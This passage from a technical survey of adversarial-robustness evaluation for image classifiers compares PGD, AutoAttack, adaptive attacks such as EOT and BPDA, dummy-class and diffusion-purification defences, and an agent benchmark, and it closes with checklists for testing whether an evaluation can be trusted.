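PGD beat APGD on five of the seven models, by 7 to 11 points on four of them. These are again wins over one component of the suite, and Doldo and colleagues do not claim to beat the whole suite. They describe the estimates from RobustBench's ensemble of attacks as marginally tighter than PGD's. In their longer runs of 1,000 iterations, PGD came within 3 points of the RobustBench figures on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100.

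They also object that the original comparison of APGD with PGD was not completely fair, because PGD could have used its iterations better by restarting as soon as it began to cycle. This is reasonable in principle, but it makes almost no difference on the Carmon model, where PGD with jumps left 61.92% and the plain PGD in the 2020 comparison, which restarted every 100 iterations whether or not it was cycling, left 61.86%.

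### The APGD figure for the Carmon model

The Carmon model is the only one that appears in both papers, and the two APGD results for it are far apart:

| Attack on the Carmon model | Source | Budget per surviving image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, step ε/4 | Croce and Hein | 5 runs of 100 iterations | 61.86% |
| Plain PGD, step ε/4 | Doldo and colleagues | up to 500 iterations | 62.02% |
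| APGD, cross-entropy | Croce and Hein | 1 run of 100 iterations | 61.74% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Croce and Hein | 5 runs of 100 iterations | 61.47% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Doldo and colleagues | 500 iterations over 5 starts | 69.35% |
| Square Attack | Croce and Hein | 5,000 queries | 66.63% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | Croce and Hein | about 9,700 passes | 59.53% |

The PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, but the APGD results differ by almost 8 points for what appears to be the same budget. Doldo and colleagues describe theirs as "500 iterations with 5 random restarts", which could mean 2,500 iterations in total, but they report exactly 500 iterations for each surviving image, so 500 is the total. The 2020 APGD did better with only 100 iterations. Doldo and colleagues' 2025 APGD result, 69.35%, is even weaker than Square Attack's.

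An error in the 2025 APGD runs is therefore more likely than a real weakness of APGD on this model. The published details don't identify the error, but they narrow the possibilities. The cause would have to leave PGD unaffected and to affect XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where APGD did slightly better than PGD. It probably isn't specific to cross-entropy. Doldo and colleagues mention that switching to the DLR loss made only a marginal difference, whereas untargeted APGD with DLR reached 60.64% on the Carmon model in 2020.

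One possibility is that APGD received probabilities instead of logits. Doldo and colleagues define a model as a function that returns probabilities, but AutoAttack's cross-entropy loss takes logits and applies the softmax itself. Given probabilities, it would apply a second softmax. Suppose a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.3 and 0.1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the three logits should be −0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. A second softmax changes these values to about −0.21, 0.16 and 0.05.

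These weights are roughly half as large but in nearly the same proportions, so most of the signs in the image gradient would not change. The mistake would do serious harm mainly where the model is so confident that rounding erases the small differences between probabilities. It could contribute to the discrepancy, but it is not clear that it could account for 8 points. The mistake may also be only in the paper's notation.

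A different denominator could also explain the gap. If 69.35% were the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack, rather than the share of all images, the ordinary robust accuracy would be 69.35% of 89.69%, or 62.20%, which is close to the PGD result. The same conversion gives 40.90% for the TRADES version of adaptive smoothing, also close to PGD's 40.30%. But it gives 64.29% for XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-10 and 48.13% for the EDM version of adaptive smoothing, which are still five and three points above PGD. For the three models with small gaps, the results are already close without conversion. The two close matches may be coincidences.

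A smaller perturbation budget or different image scaling in the APGD runs would also raise the measured accuracy. Either would normally affect all seven models, so it could be the cause only if the setting varied between runs.

The discrepancy on one model doesn't prove that the other three large gaps are wrong. APGD is most plausibly weak on the two adaptive smoothing models, where PGD usually ran for 1,000 steps without entering a cycle, unlike on most of the other models. Without the four large gaps, the table has one narrow win for PGD and two for APGD, which would suggest only that the attacks are about equally strong. A rerun could naturally start with the Carmon model, where five runs of 100 iterations should give a figure near 61.5% if the attack is working as it did in 2020.

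## Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. The attacker may search with ordinary PGD but adapts the rest of the attack, such as which parts of the defence to differentiate, which loss to maximise and what counts as an error. AutoAttack adjusts its step size during a run, but it uses the same losses and the same definition of an error on every model, and anyone designing a defence can look these up in advance.

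Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, state an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Their examples include an undefended network that rounds its logits very finely. The labels hardly change, but the gradient is zero, so PGD makes no progress. An attacker who has read the code can remove the rounding. Square Attack might also break this model, since the rounded scores still vary, but the theorem applies to a whole suite as much as to a single attack. Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles with front ends, which kept over 90% accuracy under a modified AutoAttack, are close to a real example of a defence that stops a suite without being robust.

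AutoAttack's results include four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. On two of these, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while their attacks succeeded completely. On a k-winners-take-all network, they averaged gradients over 20,000 random changes to the image at each of 100 steps, which lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack left accuracy at 18.50% on a model of the same design. The averaging takes two million gradients per image, far more than any standard suite would use on every model. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images instead of classifying them.

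### From reading the code to running the attack

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them. They say that almost all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but they also report at least four that had not. The defences that had been tested with adaptive attacks failed too, so an evaluation described as adaptive can still be weak.

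They start by reading the defense's paper and code, looking for reasons why the original attacks might have failed. They then test the most likely reason with the simplest attack that could confirm it. If that attack fails, they use what they learned to design the next one.

Implausible results are a good place to start looking for flaws in an evaluation. One ensemble reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could get more than about 10% right. The ensemble's code applied several logarithms and exponentials in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and targeted each wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 5%.

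Much of the work in designing an adaptive attack goes into finding a consistent loss, one whose increase always brings the attack closer to success. One defence combined a classifier with a detector for each class and rejected an image if the predicted class's detector gave a low score. The original attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the predicted class's detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class, made the classifier predict it and then raised that class's detector score. Repeating this for every wrong class lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

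### A longer step against an ensemble

The ensemble diversity defence by Pang and colleagues trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes and averages their predictions. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this design that suggested gradient masking, so they suspected that the original attacks, which took ten steps of ε/10, had stopped too early. PGD had also been less effective from a random start than from the unaltered image, probably because ten steps of ε/10 cannot move a pixel across the whole permitted region.

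They changed the attack one part at a time, with a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% |
| Step three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same attack repeated | 0% |

The longer step removed almost half of the reported robustness without additional computation. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original, much as FAB does. It may not have been necessary, since Pintor and colleagues later broke this defence with 100 steps of PGD. The attack is adaptive only in that someone chose its settings after examining the model and how earlier runs had failed.

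### Expectation over transformation

If a defence makes random choices r while classifying, the attacker wants a change that raises the loss on average over r. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of that average:

∇E[L(f_r(x), y)] = E[∇L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

At each step of PGD, the attacker runs the model n times on the same altered image, with new random choices each time, and computes a gradient gᵢ from each run. The attacker then averages the gradients, takes the sign of the average, and moves and clips the image as usual.

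In the earlier example, where a pixel's slope was −1 in 60% of random draws and +4 in the rest, a single gradient gives the right direction 40% of the time. Averaging 10 gradients raises this to 83%, and averaging 20 raises it to 95%, at 10 and 20 times the computation. The attacker has to average the gradients before taking the sign, because the signs themselves average −0.2, which is the wrong direction, and more draws would not correct it.

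Averaging the results of complete attacks also works poorly. Mixup inference, another of the thirteen defences, blends the input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its original evaluation averaged the adversarial examples from several complete PGD runs, and accuracy stayed at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, which lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

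EOT also cannot make up for an unsuitable loss. One detector adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits change in an unusual way. PGD with EOT had mostly failed against it because the attack produced images on which the classifier was abnormally confident, and the detector flags such images. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the adversarial images, and none once they added EOT to the new loss.

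### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles components that have no useful gradient. Suppose a defence applies a component p to an image x and passes the result to a classifier c. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the classifier's gradient at p(x) multiplied by the slope of p. If p rounds pixel values, that slope is zero almost everywhere.

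The attacker picks a differentiable function g that approximates the preprocessing step p. In the forward pass, the image goes through p itself and then the classifier c, so the attacker sees the label that the defended model would return. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces the slope of p with the slope of g. When p barely changes the image, the usual choice is g(x) = x, which has a slope of 1, so the classifier's gradient passes through to the image unchanged.

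Suppose p rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, the budget is 8 and one pixel has the value 101. The classifier receives 96, and its loss would rise if that number were higher. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA follows the classifier's gradient, so with a step of 2 it moves the pixel to 103 and then to 105, which rounds to 112.

BPDA fails if g approximates p poorly, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need it. One defence that Tramèr's team studied compressed images with a Fourier-type transform, which is easier to differentiate than it looks. They rewrote it in differentiable form and attacked the whole model directly. Successful attacks changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended network.

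### ME-Net: both techniques together

ME-Net, published in 2019, deletes random pixels, estimates them from the remaining ones and classifies the reconstructed image. The estimation has no convenient gradient, so the original evaluation used BPDA with g(x) = x. It handled the random deletions only by restarting the attack, so each step depended on a single random draw.

Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced that attack, using 200 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The model classified 35% of the images correctly, but only 15% when they averaged 40 gradients at each step. On a version of ME-Net with adversarial training, the same change lowered accuracy from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% with the same architecture, so adding the defence had made the model less robust. The network was probably trained against the weak attack, BPDA without averaging, and learned to resist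 only that attack.

Tramèr and colleagues then investigated why 15% of the images survived. They found that the reconstruction was nearly the same as the image with pixels missing, which contradicted BPDA's assumption that it would be close to the original. They therefore computed the gradient through the deletion step exactly and used BPDA only for the estimation step, but this attack was slightly weaker. When they attacked the classifier without any preprocessing, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from the classifier, which was trained on incomplete images, so a better method of handling the preprocessing would improve the attack little.

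### The case for simple attacks

Where a paper included its own adaptive attack, Tramèr and colleagues found a simpler one. They prefer simple attacks because each addition to gradient descent can introduce errors, and because a simple attack that fails is easier to diagnose.

The last defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined accepts an image only if random noise leaves the prediction nearly unchanged and a few gradient steps can change it. The original attack maximised a sum of four terms, two of which needed BPDA, and its PGD code did not take the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead used ordinary PGD to produce a misclassified image with high confidence, then searched along the straight line back to the original for a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy to less than 1% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the defence rejected none of the adversarial images.

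Choosing which part of a defense to attack can also simplify the problem. A classifier built from generative models summed four quantities for each class, but only one differed much between classes. Running PGD on that quantity alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

An attack that ends up simple can still be hard to find. On the same classifier, Tramèr and colleagues first tried more iterations, more random samples and thousands of random changes, and one of their attempts to fool its detector also failed. The argument for simplicity is mainly about how to search for an attack, and the first simple attack may not be enough.

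### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a defence that combines several older ideas. It makes noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, feeds them together into one network, and takes a separate prediction from each of many layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then does the same for each class's scores across layers. It then takes the third-highest result for each class, so that no single layer can decide the outcome.

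The defence looked convincing partly because the changes that attacks made to images resembled the target class to a human eye, as they often do with truly robust models. But Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the randomness and CrossMax were masking the gradients. They trained the defence with its published code and attacked it at 8/255. The table shows the results from their first version, on 100 test images per dataset, followed by the corrected final result.

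| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further PGD steps on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated rounds of those steps, first version | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Full attack, corrected version | 11% | 14% |

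The figures changed because of a bug in the repeated rounds, documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). In each round, PGD kept every pixel within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each round after the first started from the previous round's altered image, so changes could add up beyond that limit. In Fort's replication, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and the default of 20 rounds could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. The error arose in an added stage of the attack, where one would expect errors given the argument for simplicity. Comparing the final images with the originals would have exposed it.

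The fine-tuning row may also be affected. On CIFAR-100, the corrected full attack left slightly more images correctly classified than fine-tuning did in the first version, even though the full attack includes fine-tuning. With 100 images, a difference this small could be chance.

Plain PGD beat the full AutoAttack suite here by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, far larger margins than the one-image and three-image wins in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PGD's 500 steps, five times as many as in a standard AutoAttack gradient run, which help against the defence's randomness. Because the defence is random, RobustBench would exclude it, and the result is not evidence that PGD beats the suite on ordinary deterministic models.

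Fort replies that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. In a preliminary test with attacks that stayed within the limit, a stronger version combining 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the corrected 14%, because the models differ, but it is far below the AutoAttack estimate. Fort also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images. Given a short list of classes, most people agreed with the model's wrong answer, for example calling an altered house a road. If this were common, some answers counted as errors at 8/255 would be reasonable, but two images are too few to show how common it is.

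### A harmless extra class

Most attacks treat any label other than the correct one as an error. Dummy-class defences break this assumption. For a problem with K classes, the network has 2K logits, and each real class has its own dummy. Training steers clean images towards the real class and adversarial ones towards its dummy. At prediction time, the model converts a dummy label back to the real class, so an image of a cat classified as "dummy cat" still counts as a cat.

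Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 6 for cat, 5 for dummy cat and 2 for dog, the highest of the other real classes. The ordinary margin loss is the highest logit other than cat's, minus cat's, so an attack that maximizes it raises the dummy cat logit relative to the cat logit. If the logits become 3, 7 and 3, the loss rises from −1 to 4, which would mean a misclassification in an ordinary classifier. But this model still answers "cat" because it counts dummy cat as cat, and the dog logit is still 4 below the higher of the two cat logits, as it was at the start.

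Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, replace this loss with a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class y and one for its dummy:

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y + K), where α = 1/(1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K})))

The constant c controls how quickly the weight shifts to whichever of the two logits is higher. DAWA also divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, to avoid rounding problems. Without that division and with c = 1, the gradient is exactly that of −log(p_y + p_{y+K}), the cross-entropy loss that results from treating the true class and its dummy as one class. Yu and colleagues do not include this simpler loss in their comparison, so it's unclear how much the rest of DAWA adds.

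DUCAT, a dummy-class method, was tested with three kinds of adversarial training. The last column adds targeted runs, for a total of 1,000 steps.

| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA with targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
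| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 70.71% | 29.56% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 34.32% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency training | 72.29% | 30.73% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

PGD and the 100-step version of DAWA used the same number of steps, step-size schedule and momentum, so the loss accounts for the difference of 30.7 points on the first model. The margin loss did even worse than PGD's cross-entropy there, leaving 73.03%. That fits the explanation, since the margin loss puts all its upward pressure on the single highest rival, which is often the dummy. (A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different figures for this model, including 35.60% for DAWA and 56.80% for AutoAttack, but the gap is still large.)

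Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack reports success when an image lands in the dummy class. If the final score had counted those images as errors, it would have been too low, but 58.61% is too high. That score therefore makes sense only if the final count converted dummy labels back to real ones. The error then comes from the search, which moves images toward the dummy class and may stop once they reach it.

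### Purifying images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to the input, removes the noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result. The added noise is meant to drown out the adversarial change so that the diffusion model removes both.

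Diffusion purification cleans an input in a sequence of steps, and an attacker has to differentiate through all of them. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack fails on these defences because the gradients vanish or explode, the computation needs too much memory and the added noise makes the results vary. DiffAttack runs the sequence in segments to save memory, and adds a loss term that makes the purifier's reconstruction less accurate. It lowered the robust accuracy of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88%.

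DiffPure's original evaluation included adaptive attacks, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) criticises their gradient method because its accuracy depends on the underlying numerical solver. The DiffPure paper also cites the model's high accuracy under Square Attack as direct evidence that gradient masking is not a problem. This evidence is weak because random outputs also hinder Square Attack, as Boytsov and colleagues showed with their ensembles.

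Kassis and colleagues introduced a stronger attack, DiffBreak, in 2025. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purification defence, describes DiffBreak as making smooth, low-frequency changes that look natural and are hard for denoisers to remove. In TARO's tests on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. But DiffBreak limits perceptual similarity instead of the largest pixel change, so this result belongs to a different threat model and does not replace the 46.88%.

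The TARO defence kept 90.10% under the same attack. DiffBreak's designers had other purifiers in mind, so Tramèr and colleagues would treat this kind of result as a sanity check. An attacker who studied TARO might do much better.

### Automating the work

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand. Yao and colleagues challenged this in 2021 with a program that searches for an attack on each model by combining reusable parts, such as losses, attack algorithms and ways of changing the network to make it easier to attack. On ten of the 24 defences they tested, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did.

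An automated search for attacks goes beyond a fixed suite because it adapts the attack to the defence, but it can only combine parts that someone has supplied. If all of its losses counted a dummy-class prediction as an error, it could try every combination without finding the flaw in DUCAT, a defence that adds dummy classes to the network's outputs.

Adaptive Auto Attack, which Ye Liu and colleagues published in 2022, is a different method with the same abbreviation, A³. It learns good starting directions from its earlier successes on a model and abandons images that seem too hard, which saves computation. It does not look for a new loss or a way around a component of the defense.

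Language models can in principle read a defence's code and write new parts for an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published image defences and on 24 simpler versions written for a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11 of the 51 published implementations and 13 of the 24 simpler versions. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on about 13% of the published implementations and 18 of the simpler versions.

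The agents worked in four stages. Of the 51 published implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form and made 22 of those differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Many failures were ordinary software problems, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Other failures came from the adaptive part of the attack. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps but never correctly identified how to fix their direction.

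The newest models in this test date from early 2025, so the counts do not measure what current agents can do. The models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training, though giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the original defence, because they sometimes had to use simplified versions or suboptimal settings.

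### Skill and fair comparison

A drawback of adaptive attacks is that their results depend on who runs them. A defence that experts attack for a week will usually look less robust than one that its own designers attack for an afternoon, and designers have little incentive to break their own work. AutoAttack at least gives every model the same test, which is a good reason to keep running it, particularly on the adversarially trained models for which its results have held up.

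The same test can be harder for some defences than for others, though. On CIFAR-10, DUCAT with standard adversarial training scores more than eight points higher than DUCAT with MART under AutoAttack, but ten points lower under DAWA with targets. Someone choosing between the two models by AutoAttack score would therefore pick the one that appears less robust under the strongest attack available. When defences share a mechanism, as these do, evaluators can run the same adaptive attack on all of them, which makes the comparison both uniform and relevant.

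For unrelated defences, the attacker's skill remains a problem when an attack fails, because readers must judge whether the attacker tried hard enough. When Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 11% accuracy on the defence with one detector per class, they gave reasons to think they could do little better. The defence and the attack were both simple, and doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They also cited the defence's interpretable behaviour, since attacks with no limit on perturbation size produced recognisable images of the target class. Four years later, Ensemble everything everywhere had the same property but still lost most of its measured robustness.

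## How to test whether an evaluation can be trusted

When an attack fails, the evaluator has to decide whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. No test can settle this for certain, but many inflated robustness scores come from ordinary faults that an evaluator can check for, such as too few steps, an unsuitable loss or a bug.

### An order of work

1. State the threat model: the permitted changes, the budget and what the attacker knows. Without one, as Carlini and colleagues point out, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would. They let a defence keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the model. Random choices made afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the outputs does not.

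2. Confirm that the attack receives logits and that the model is in evaluation mode. Outputs that are never negative and always add up to 1 are probabilities, not logits.

3. Reproduce a published score on a known model with the same code. The RobustBench software package includes a collection of robust models for easy use. The Carmon model, for instance, should score about 59.5% under AutoAttack and 61.7% under APGD on cross-entropy. A large discrepancy means that something in the set-up is wrong. The full test set is best for this, because a random sample of 1,000 images can shift the score by about three points either way.

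4. Run the suite, score each attack separately, and save a record of which images each one broke. Read the log as well. Boytsov and colleagues found AutoAttack's warning about randomness easy to miss.

5. Add plain PGD with several fixed steps, such as ε/10, ε/4, ε and 2ε, on both cross-entropy and the margin loss. The longest step beat APGD on several published models, and nobody can tell beforehand which models those will be. Carlini and colleagues suggest random starts too, and mention that earlier work found at least ten effective.

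6. Add a gradient-free attack with a larger budget than the suite's 5,000 queries. According to Carlini and colleagues, such attacks sometimes need more than 100,000. They also recommend an attack that uses only the predicted label. It is slow, but a defence that distorts its scores is less likely to stop it by accident.

7. Write an adaptive attack, using what the earlier results suggest about the defence. Try it first on a deliberately weakened model, because an attack that never works on anything would make every defence look robust.

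8. Count an image as broken if any of these attacks broke it within the threat model. Publish the resulting accuracy with the attack settings, the code and the trained weights.

The first three steps take little time, and a mistake in any of them can spoil all the later results. The adaptive attack comes near the end because it takes the most work.

### Sanity checks

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist for finding common evaluation flaws, which includes several tests of whether an attack behaves as it should. They warn that passing every item is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. A useless defence could pass them all, and the adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues, which were among the strongest at the time, failed at least one.

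| Check | What failing it suggests | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| With no limit on the change, accuracy falls to zero | The attack has a bug or gets stuck | The attack can replace an image but misses subtle changes |
| Accuracy never rises as the budget grows | The attack wastes the larger budget | The attack is too weak at every budget |
| Doubling the iterations breaks no more images | If it does break more, the run was too short | The attack is in a cycle |
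| Many steps beat a single step | The steps are too short, or the gradients mislead the attack | The first gradient was misleading too |
| Gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones on nearly every image | The model masks its gradients, or the loss is unsuitable | Randomness weakens both kinds of attack |
| The attack succeeds after the evaluator removes the defence | The attack itself is faulty | The fault arises only with the defence in place |

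An attacker who can change each pixel by up to half its range can turn every image the same grey. Accuracy should then be no better than guessing, though it need not fall to zero as it should with an unlimited budget.

More iterations can never raise measured robust accuracy if the attack keeps every success. But a longer APGD run can miss images that a shorter one broke, so an evaluator who doubles the iterations should count an image as broken if either run broke it, then compare that combined result with the first run. Successes at a smaller budget should likewise count at a larger one, since an adversarial example within 4/255 is also valid at 8/255.

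The ensemble diversity defence would have failed the doubling check, because increasing the attack from 50 to 250 steps halved the defence's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, so limited computation is a poor reason to stop early.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues automated this kind of checking with six indicators. For each image, an indicator equals 1 if it detects a problem and 0 otherwise. The first two indicators concern the loss surface, and the other four the attack.

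| Failure | The indicator is 1 when | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is exactly zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Stochastic or very noisy gradients | The loss varies by 10% or more near the image | Averaging gradients (EOT) |
| Implementation error | The last point is correctly classified but an earlier one was not | Return the best point |
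| No convergence | The best loss is still improving by 1% or more at the end | More steps or longer ones |
| Non-adaptive attack | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unreachable misclassification | An attack with no limit on the change fails | Change the loss |

The second and fourth indicators need a calculation. For the second, the evaluator computes the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, and then takes

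V = average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, capped at 1

For the fourth, let Bₜ be the best loss that the attack has found by step t. After n steps, the measure is

D = |Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁₀| / (largest B − smallest B)

so it gives the share of the whole improvement that came in the last ten steps.

The evaluator computes the first two indicators on ten images before the main attack, since a bad gradient would waste the full run. After the attack, the evaluator computes the implementation, convergence and transfer indicators. If these show no problem and the attack has still failed, the evaluator runs the unlimited attack on ten images.

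AutoAttack can inflate robustness scores when an evaluator creates images on one model and tests them on another. If AutoAttack finds no adversarial example on the first model, it returns the original image, so the second model is tested on an unaltered image.

Besides the three repaired evaluations described under gradient masking, Pintor and colleagues fixed four others, again with 100 images each:

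| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Detector based on noise and gradient steps | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

(The paper's text gives 0.01% for the repaired JPEG result, but that is impossible with 100 images. The table in the paper gives the fraction 0.01, or 1%.)

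Testing with only one loss is risky, whether that loss is cross-entropy or DLR. DLR did much worse than cross-entropy on the two defences that reject images. Deep neural rejection gives nearly equal scores to every class on images unlike its training data, which makes the DLR denominator extremely small. Cross-entropy failed on the distilled network, which has very large logits.

Plain PGD triggered none of the indicators on two control models, one undefended and one adversarially trained. The unlimited attack was worse at separating sound evaluations from faulty ones. It failed on six recent defences, including the Carmon model, where APGD with cross-entropy failed to fool the model on four of ten images. This may be partly because APGD's first step is twice the budget. With an unlimited budget, that step would push almost every pixel value to its minimum or maximum, which is a poor place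 to start a search.

Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack may still exist even when none of the six indicators finds a problem. For example, PGD with a step of 0.25 gets stuck on the rippled loss from the section on gradient masking, but the gradient is not zero, the loss near the image varies by only about 7.5%, and the best loss stops improving after the first step. Only the unlimited attack would reveal this problem.

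### Planting an adversarial example

Another way to test an attack is to give it a model that certainly has adversarial examples. Roland Zimmermann and three colleagues describe how to build one in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The procedure keeps the defended network up to its last layer and replaces that layer separately for each test image:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the permitted region and one point at a corner of it.
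2. Pass them all through the network and record the features that reach the last layer.
3. Train a new two-class layer that puts the original image and the 999 points in one class and the corner point in the other. If no layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Move the boundary between the classes very close to the corner point, so that the attack has only a small region to find.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

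The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so any failure to find one must be due to the attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try 200 random points from the interior and 200 random corners. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

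Eleven of 13 published evaluations failed the test when it was run on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Nobody had yet broken two of the defences in those failed evaluations, and the low scores led to new attacks on both. The original attack on one of them had scored 0.04 because its code left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, which changed the model during the attack. Freezing those layers and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the test score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence included a detector that the original attack had ignored. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

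For a detector, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts in the ordinary version of the test and one that it rejects in an inverted version. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the model's predicted label even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not expose this because the new classifier labels every unaltered image correctly. The other evaluation was of feature scattering, one of the defences on which PGD with a step of 2ε beat APGD. In that test, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

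An attack's adversarial examples are still valid if it scores low on the test. Four of the improved attacks broke their defences but scored below 0.95. On one of these defences, by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD left 32.32% of the images correctly classified, APGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%. FAB was also the strongest of the three in the test. It still found an example every time as the researchers moved the boundary closer to the planted point, while PGD and APGD succeeded less often.

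Passing the test shows that an attack can find a small region of error through this network's features and within this budget. The test replaces the network's last layer, so passing gives no evidence about faults in the original one. For example, an attack that mistakes a harmless dummy class for an error could pass, because the new classifier has no dummy classes. Finding an error at a corner of the allowed perturbation region also doesn't show that an attack can find errors elsewhere in it, and PGD with a step of 2ε visits almost only corners. The DLR loss doesn't work with two classes, so an evaluator would have to change part of AutoAttack to run it on this test.

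### Diagnosing a gap: 41% against 48%

Suppose a model labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack, 41% after PGD, and 48% after the suite. These scores show only that PGD broke 70 more images than the suite, so the evaluator should start with the saved records for each image. Either row below would produce the same two scores. The first column includes the 150 images that the model mislabels before any attack.

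| | Broken by both | Only by PGD | Only by the suite | By neither | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 515 | 75 | 5 | 405 | 40.5% |
| Case 2 | 320 | 270 | 200 | 210 | 21.0% |

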